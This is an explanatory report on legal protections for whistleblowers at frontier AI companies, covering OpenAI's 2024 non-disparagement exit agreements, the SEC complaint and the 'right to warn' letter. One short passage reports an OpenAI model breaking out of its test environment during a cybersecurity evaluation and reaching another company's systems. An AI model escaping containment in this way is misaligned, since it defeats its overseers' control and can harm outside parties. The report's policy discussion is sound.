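# Whistleblower protections for employees of frontier AI companies

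## What is a whistleblower protection, and why did existing law miss AI employees?

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation they work for, or used to work for, to someone who can act on it. A whistleblower protection is a law that forbids the employer from punishing them for the report. American legislatures have mostly written these laws one industry at a time, for groups such as railroad workers, airline staff and nuclear plant employees. Until 2025, no American legislature had passed a whistleblower law specifically for employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

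Employees of frontier AI companies matter as whistleblowers because the companies leave much of their research unpublished and outsiders cannot inspect it. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to spot its dangers.

### At-will employment

Whistleblower laws exist because American employers can otherwise dismiss people for almost any reason. Under "at will" employment, either side can end the job at any time, for any reason that is not illegal or for no reason. The National Conference of State Legislatures describes this as the presumption in every state except Montana, and notes that the employer may also cut pay or benefits without notice. In California, either party may end a job with no specified term by giving notice, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. An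 individual contract can give an employee more security, but companies usually negotiate such contracts only with senior staff.

A whistleblower protection makes it illegal to fire an employee for one particular reason. An employee whose warning about a danger falls outside that protection is no safer from dismissal than one whose manager dislikes them.

### Four questions to ask of any whistleblower law

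These laws vary widely, but four questions are enough to analyze any of them: who may report, about what, to whom, and what happens to an employer that retaliates.

Most whistleblower statutes cover current and former employees. Some also cover job applicants, interns and volunteers, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* by the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of Congress. Frontier AI companies frequently hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails) and other safety evaluations, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A law that protects only employees can therefore leave out the contractor who ran a safety test.

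What the employee reports matters even more. Many laws protect only reports that someone broke the law, while others also protect reports of a serious danger, even if no one broke a rule. The employee does not usually have to be right. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, which also investigates many retaliation complaints, takes the view that the law generally protects a mistaken report if the employee believed it reasonably and in good faith.

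*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of recipient: someone inside the organisation, a government body, and the public, which often means the press. Internal channels include a manager, the board or an anonymous company inbox, while external channels include an attorney general or a federal agency. Going to a newspaper is riskier. Some laws protect it, but neither the California nor the New York statute described below does. When the law covers the person reporting, the subject and the recipient, the report is a protected disclosure, and the employer may not punish the person who made it.

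Retaliation means punishing an employee for making a report, such as by dismissing them, demoting them or cutting their pay. To find unlawful retaliation, OSHA must establish that the employee made a protected report, that the employer knew of it or suspected it, that the employer then acted against the employee, and that the report caused the action. Causation is usually the hardest of these to prove because few employers put their motives in writing. How much proof the employee needs depends on the statute. Under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most civil servants in the executive branch, the employee only has to show that the report was a contributing factor. Some other laws require more.

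An employee who wins a claim may get back their job, lost wages and legal costs. Deadlines for filing range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, and a claim filed on time can still take years. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, according to Wilson and colleagues.

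### Contracts that keep employees quiet

The agreements people sign when they join or leave a company are a separate obstacle. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them from revealing confidential information, such as an internal test result. A non-disparagement clause forbids them from criticising the company, even using public information, so an engineer could not call the company reckless based on its own press releases. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became a public controversy in 2024, contained both.

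American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy. A judge might well refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee cannot know that in advance. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that this uncertainty is itself a powerful deterrent. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that they knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. One employee's answer doesn't show how common this belief is.

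Trade secret law adds to the risk, since an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act has offered immunity since 2016, but only if the employee discloses the secret in confidence, to a government official or an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The last condition is a problem for AI employees because their safety concerns may not involve a suspected violation of law.

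### The patchwork before 2025

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Instead, many separate statutes protect private-sector employees, each tied to an industry or a kind of wrongdoing. OSHA alone enforces more than 20 of them, covering matters from pipelines and nuclear safety to tax and money laundering. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) includes entries from two different acts on asbestos in schools, but the technology industry has no statute of its own.

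AI employees therefore had to rely on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects people who report unsafe conditions at work, which is little help when the danger is to people outside the workplace. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report securities violations and several kinds of fraud at publicly traded companies, but many AI developers were private. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can pay them a reward.

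A creative legal argument can bring an AI danger under these financial laws. If a company publicly promised to test its models carefully and then did not, it may have misled its investors. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a company that made no safety promises has not broken any, however dangerous its models are. As a result, employees of the least careful developer could have the weakest claim.

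Judges have made a further exception to at-will employment, for dismissals that violate public policy. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that recognise it, but add that courts have required the whistleblower to point to a specific violation of a statute. California's courts have been somewhat more generous. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co*, an at-will quality control inspector at a firm that made fuselage and wing components for aircraft alleged that the firm had fired him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court held that federal aviation regulations could supply the public policy behind such a claim, as CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, explains in *Avoiding Public Policy Violations Overview*. Without those regulations, the inspector would have had very little basis for his claim. An AI employee would have been in that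 position, because nobody had written equivalent regulations for AI models.

### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so the state's general whistleblower statute mattered more to their staff than any federal law. The legislature enacted it in 1984, according to Justice Liu's opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*

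Section 1102.5 is a strong law for what it covers. It protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule (text at FindLaw). They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and those the company suspects are about to report. Companies may not adopt policies that prevent such reports. An employer that retaliates faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee on top of other remedies, and the court may also award attorney's fees.

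The section protects only employees, not contractors. It also lets employers act against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues accept that an AI company's safety processes might qualify as trade secrets, but think that the results, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not. An employee could perhaps report that a model had failed a test without explaining how the test worked.

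The most serious limit is the requirement of a violation.

### A danger that breaks no rule

Suppose an engineer on a safety-testing team finds that a new model, with a little work to get past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company knows this and releases the model anyway, and the engineer wants to warn the government. The Institute for Law & AI uses a case like this to show a gap in section 1102.5, which applies only if the company's conduct violated a law or regulation. Before 2025, no American law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI.

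The other protections fail for much the same reason. The company has not deceived its investors, so the financial laws do not apply. No regulation establishes a public policy that a judge could enforce. The immunity for trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. The non-disclosure agreement is still in force, and the engineer is still employed at will. The company could dismiss the engineer immediately, and the engineer would have no clear claim against it.

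As a result, California protects an employee who reasonably, even if wrongly, suspects the company of breaking an obscure local rule, but not an engineer who is right about the weapon.

It can be unclear whether an AI company has broken any law. Bullock and Arnold describe a company that learns its model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and misrepresents the test results in public. They think an enterprising prosecutor might bring successful charges after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But an employee has to decide whether to report before the disaster, and Bullock and Arnold doubt that one who reported the results in confidence and was then fired would have any legal recourse.

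Protecting whistleblowers only when they report law-breaking works fairly well in an industry like aviation, where regulators have had decades to turn known dangers into rules, but new technology develops faster than rules can be written. Bullock and Arnold compare the problem to Napster, the file-sharing service that appeared in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and by the time courts had settled the matter, successors with slightly different technology had raised the question again. The Supreme Court did not rule against those successors until 2005.

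In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure. If the law did, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under cover of whistleblowing. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help others reproduce it. The Institute for Law & AI raises both objections and takes them seriously. But both concern disclosures to competitors or the public, and they are much weaker against an engineer's confidential report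 to a government office.

### New York's broader law

By 2025, US law already protected some workers who reported a danger, even if no law had been broken. It covered federal employees who reported a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and railroad workers who reported hazardous safety or security conditions, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*.

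New York gives this protection to private-sector workers in general. Its original 1984 statute was much narrower. Outside health care fraud, it required a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger. *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021), from the law firm Proskauer, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the broader version in October 2021, to take effect the following January. Under the current section 740 of the state's Labor Law, reproduced by FindLaw, a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is enough. The section also covers former employees and independent contractors.

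However, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The law waives this requirement if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believes that the company will destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The engineer with the bioweapon finding could probably rely on that last exception. A court could then order the employer to reinstate the engineer and make up the lost pay, and could add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

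Like New York, Illinois is one of the few states that protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. Neither state's law was much help to an engineer in San Francisco, whose employment came under the California Labor Code.

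## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and how were they undone?

Contracts that keep a company's former staff quiet rarely become public, but OpenAI's exit agreements did in May 2024. Within a week, the company had promised to drop the harshest terms.

That month two of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike had together led the company's team on controlling AI much smarter than humans. Leike's first public statement was "I resigned." A few days later he explained that he worried about the company's commitment to safety, but other former employees were saying nothing, and outsiders did not know why.

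On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which described an exit agreement that banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, reproduced the key documents.

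### How the agreement worked

At a start-up like OpenAI, equity can be worth far more than salary. It vests gradually, and employees think of vested equity as theirs, like wages already in the bank.

Under the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages that equity, former employees lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over the job. When someone left, OpenAI sent the release with a termination letter that repeated the 60-day condition.

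*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of the release. Besides promising not to sue, departing employees agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a way calculated to harm its reputation. On its face, this clause covered true criticism too, because a disparaging statement, unlike a defamatory one, does not have to be false. They also had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, without limit. The post points out that one critical blog post could in principle cost its author more than everything they owned.

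A contract normally needs "consideration", meaning that each side gives the other something of value. A company that wants a departing employee's silence would usually offer extra money, but OpenAI offered to let people keep the vested equity they already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign the exit papers, even though the underlying rule allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing could affect their equity. According to *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), the company gave way when people persisted, but someone who trusted the first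 email would not have known that. A lawyer who drafts such agreements, and who had set out to defend OpenAI's as mostly standard, told Mowshowitz that seven days was highly unusual and that OpenAI could not fairly stretch a "release of claims" into a lifelong ban on criticism.

After one departing employee refused the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat from the possible loss of his units to exclusion from future tender offers. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for these occasional sales, which the company controlled. Someone excluded from every sale would still own the units but might never get any money for them.

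OpenAI showed employees the release only when they left. The secrecy clause kept this arrangement going because people who had signed the release could not warn current employees about it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI Exodus* puts his equity at 85% of his family's net worth.

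If he signed, he would keep the equity, which made up most of his family's wealth, but he could never publicly criticise the company he had lost confidence in, or explain that a contract was stopping him. If he refused, he would lose the equity, as far as anyone outside the company's leadership could tell. He would then be free to give his opinion of OpenAI. However, the papers he had signed when he joined would still limit what he could reveal about what he had seen there, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

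Most people understandably signed. A person who refuses bears the whole cost, while the benefit of any criticism goes mostly to others, and one more critical post might change nothing.

Kokotajlo refused anyway. He had never accepted the secrecy clause, so he could talk about the agreement. He confirmed publicly that he had given up his equity to avoid signing. Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That may be slightly overstated, because *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* names three other former employees who either did not sign or never received the offer. But the secrecy depended on nearly everyone signing, and one refusal was enough to expose the agreement.

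### The apology and the signatures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that he had not known about it and should have. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI.

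The claim that nobody lost any equity may well be true, but it offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI would not have needed to take anyone's equity if the threat of doing so was enough to make people comply.

Altman's claim that he did not know about the equity clauses is harder to accept. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the termination letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Altman himself signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Those papers contained the 60-day clause and also allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. When Vox asked how these clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

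Altman could have signed this document without noticing a few of its clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. That explanation is less plausible for Kwon, whose letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. Mowshowitz adds that the provision was far too unusual for lawyers to have included it as routine wording.

Kwon told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April. By either account the company knew by late April, yet exit papers dated 29 April and signed by Lightcap still contained the old language.

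Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from employees at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also forbids the company from criticising the employee.

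### What the release covered

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message as promising that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. Under that promise, Kokotajlo would keep his equity too.

It was less clear how many people OpenAI had released from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg reported that it had released most former employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreements, but found only five who had publicly said they were released. It suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone.

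Piper disagreed in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them from their non-disparagement clauses. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but the ones she knew of could get a release by asking. Nobody had told her they were still bound, except where the clause was mutual, as it was for Sutskever and probably for the former OpenAI staff who now led Anthropic.

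Piper's evidence is better than the count of five announcements out of 500, although half a dozen people is a small sample. Most people who get an email from a former employer's HR department do not post about it, and some may have thought they were not allowed to. One former employee wrote that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and that they had stayed silent until HR gave them permission to speak.

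The legal force of these emails was uncertain. In some, OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing" the person from the non-disparagement clause. In others, it wrote only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Beth Barnes, a former employee who had signed the agreement and now led research at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, noted that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. But Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

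OpenAI also kept its control over share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. Mowshowitz observes that this is different from promising that people can sell regardless of what they have signed or said. Former employees who still held units had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

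The largest gap in the May release was that it left ordinary confidentiality obligations in place. Barnes did not remember ever worrying about the financial penalties for disparagement, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In Barnes's view, confidentiality agreements held back safety criticism of AI companies more, because they cover anything an employee observed inside the company. Barnes thought the same of informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research, which the release also left unchanged.

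OpenAI made these changes under pressure from the press and its own staff. No AI law required them. Whether California's SB 53 would now forbid such a clause is a separate question.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous current or former employees also filed a complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024. The letter became public on 13 July.

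The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had an interest in these contracts because of a rule it made under the Dodd-Frank Act. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explains that the rule bars companies from impeding people's communication with the agency about possible securities violations. The rule applies to the wording of a contract, so a company can break it without suing or firing anyone.

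KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements allegedly broke securities law. They also had to waive the payments Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) adds that the agreements might also violate federal obstruction of justice laws.

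By then OpenAI had promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses, but this did not necessarily protect it from sanctions. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though it had agreed to fix the wording and contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule in agreements with its clients. Kohn asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement, inspect all its contracts containing a non-disclosure agreement, and make the company tell past and present staff that they had a right to report.

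Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced an outcome of the complaint.

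Like the other financial laws, the SEC's rule gave little protection to someone worried about a dangerous model. OpenAI could probably have complied by adding whistleblower exceptions to its contracts while keeping the lifelong ban on publicly criticising the company.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024 a LessWrong user wrote that the company had asked at least one employee to sign one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were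 free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that their agreement had explicitly forbidden disclosure. Anthropic then clarified that it was not denying that it had ever offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. It released that person from the agreement entirely, but said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

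Companies typically offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who turns it down often loses a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned. At OpenAI, people stood to lose millions of dollars in vested equity that they already had. The secrecy was just as bad in both cases, because outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had accepted money to keep quiet.

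### Why it mattered to people who did not share the leavers' fears

The leaked papers were about contracts and revealed no dangerous model, so a reader could accept all this and still think Kokotajlo was wrong about AGI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raises a reasonable question about the former staff behind the "right to warn" letter of June 2024.

In its exit agreement, OpenAI asked departing employees for the same lifelong silence whether or not they had anything alarming to say. The agreement covered complaints about a bad manager or a misleading advertisement as well as warnings about human extinction. Because hardly anyone knew about it, the public could easily take former employees' silence as a sign that they had no serious complaints.

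Some of those former employees had moved into jobs where the public relied on their judgement of AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed people who worked on AI policy or safety evaluations, including at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes, and asked them to say whether they were still bound. Several replied that they had never signed an agreement. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been bound by one himself, doubted that an agreement would have constrained such people much in their official duties, since they already have good reasons to avoid disparaging companies.

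Hilton may be right, but nobody outside could check. A government evaluator's lack of criticism of a company is informative only if the evaluator was free to criticize it. People who want AI companies to face the same routine checks as other industries need to be able to rely on that freedom, even if they expect the checks to find nothing alarming.

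## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and how was it answered?

On 4 June 2024, two weeks after OpenAI promised to drop its ban on criticism, a group of current and former AI employees asked every frontier company to go much further. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit papers. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free.

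### Who signed

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. So did Ramana Kumar, who had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The other six signed anonymously; four still worked at OpenAI and two had left.

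All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names, and Nanda was the only person to sign openly while working at one of the companies. This fits the letter's complaint that staff feared retaliation, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have retaliated. Anonymity also weakened the letter as evidence, because readers could not tell whether the four employees, who had the most recent knowledge of OpenAI, tested models for dangers or did unrelated work. They were also a small fraction of the staff, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI #8*. Open letters by AI employees have since become much larger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

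The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the 2024 letter. Their support helped show that concern about the risks was respectable, but evidence about what happened inside the companies still had to come from staff.

### The argument

The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The rest of their argument applies to all of these risks. AI companies know much that the public doesn't about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not expect unusual corporate structures to change that. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

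That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal acts.

Mowshowitz quotes Hilton's example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. Hilton thought the plan thorough, but feared that commercial pressure might leave the teams too little time to carry it out. That would break the company's promise but not the law, so an employee who saw it happen could report it only to OpenAI.

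None of this establishes that the companies were hiding anything serious. Platformer complained that the charges felt thin. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, but outsiders have no way to check whether they do.

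Nanda had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or Anthropic, but signed the letter on the principle that any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust. Lessig compared the right to warn to fire alarms, which schools install without waiting for evidence of a fire.

### Criticism, reporting and confidentiality

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles. The first was that a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover excluding someone from share sales, a power OpenAI had kept when it gave up its other threats. But the principle covers only risk-related criticism, so a company could still forbid a former employee to complain about a bad manager.

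Because freedom to criticise is of limited use to someone whose evidence is confidential, the signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way to report concerns to the company's board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders argued that the report should reach people outside the company at the same time as the board, because a company's leaders have an incentive to minimise problems that could embarrass it. His example of a bad system was a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling. The independent organisation would keep the details secret, but could warn the public that it had received several worrying reports about a company.

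Leopold Aschenbrenner's case suggests why access to the board may not be enough. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises, the former member of OpenAI's safety staff sent the board a memo about poor security after a major security incident, and human resources formally warned him for it. When OpenAI later fired him, it allegedly told him that the memo was why he was being dismissed instead of warned again. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information. This is only his side, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI.

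The third principle was a "culture of open criticism", in which staff could raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets. Saunders argued that companies can define "confidential" to mean everything that isn't public. For example, managers might say openly at work that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions. An employee could repeat this without helping a competitor, but a broad non-disclosure agreement would forbid it.

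Mowshowitz thought all three of these requests should be uncontroversial, but doubted that companies would manage the open culture. As Saunders reads the last request, employees could take confidential information to the public without first trying any other route, if it contained no trade secrets. Many ordinary employers would object to that, so Mowshowitz's view of this request seems too generous.

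### Going public as a last resort

Most of the argument was about the fourth principle, which commits a company not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should start with the anonymous reporting process once an adequate one existed. Until then, employees would remain free to go public, so at a company without an adequate process, they could have done so as a first step.

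This principle has no exception for trade secrets, and Saunders took it to cover all confidential information related to the concern. He gave the example of an employee, Eve, whose company gives itself 30 days to answer an anonymous report. The company misses the deadline, and Eve talks to a journalist, revealing as little as she can. Saunders would not defend an employee who skipped the process and posted a rant containing the company's intellectual property.

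The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the company replies on day 29 that it has investigated and disagrees with Eve. The letter doesn't define failure, so it is unclear whether the process has failed or has worked and gone against her. Saunders wanted companies not to retaliate against anyone who goes public claiming that the process failed, which leaves much of the judgement to the employee.

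Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some of those secrets could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Achiam also thought the letter threatened a useful arrangement in which AI companies had let their staff talk freely in public about the risk of catastrophe, provided that they kept confidential information to themselves. If product teams began to fear leaks, Achiam argued, they would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings.

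That last point is serious because safety researchers who are excluded from discussions will have less to warn anyone about. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought Askell into discussions of product launches to hear ethical concerns, knowing that this might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted Askell to be reasonable. But this is one person's experience at one company, and it concerns objections raised internally, which colleagues may view very differently from a call to a newspaper.

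Signing the letter did not prevent at least three people from working at AI companies. AIWI reports that Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic and that Nanda leads a research team at DeepMind. But asking for a right to disclose secrets is much milder than disclosing them.

The best argument for allowing employees to go public as a last resort is that it gives companies a reason to make the other routes work. Without that principle, a company could set up a hotline, ignore every call and face no consequences. Saunders thought that if the other processes were fair and responsive, nobody should ever need to go public.

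Mowshowitz disagreed that the principle gave employees carte blanche and agreed that they needed some fallback, but he still thought it went too far. He doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He preferred to keep the rule against leaking and rely on people to break it in a true emergency and accept the consequences, which he called a duty to warn rather than a right.

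A duty to warn depends on finding people who will accept financial ruin, and Kokotajlo was one of the few who would. Heavy penalties discourage frivolous leaks, but they also silence people who have good evidence and can't afford them.

Mowshowitz's distinction between kinds of retaliation is more promising. He treated being fired, losing equity and being sued for damages separately, and thought it highly reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people who raise an alarm. A company could then still fire someone who published its secrets, but could not bankrupt them with a lawsuit.

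What the employee reveals also matters. The Institute for Law & AI worries about disclosures that help others reproduce a dangerous capability. This concern applies strongly to technical instructions, but hardly at all to the news that a company skipped a safety test. The letter's only limit on what people could reveal was that they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

### How the companies replied

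OpenAI responded the same day. Its spokesperson said that the company was proud of its safety record, that "rigorous debate is crucial", and that it would keep talking to governments and civil society. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders. At the time, the hotline was about two months old and the committee about a week old.

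The signatories had asked for an anonymous hotline, but they also wanted reports to reach regulators and independent experts, which OpenAI did not offer in its reply. OpenAI also did not say what would happen to an employee who went public after the hotline had failed. Ziegler told CNN that it was very hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments.

Google declined to comment to the New York Times, and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. Mowshowitz wrote that he preferred Google's response to OpenAI's.

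None of the signatories worked at Anthropic at the time. The Washington Post asked the company for comment but did not get an immediate reply, according to Verma and Tiku in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. McCandlish's promises in July about Anthropic's severance agreements met much of the first principle. McCandlish also described an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Like OpenAI's hotline, it was internal, and an employee worried about a danger that the policy did not cover would have needed another way to report it.

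None of these replies accepted the four principles as a whole. Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters from employees achieve little without public support, and that big technology companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and then enforce them.

### Saunders's testimony

Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, made the case to Congress on 17 September 2024, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He attached the letter to his testimony.

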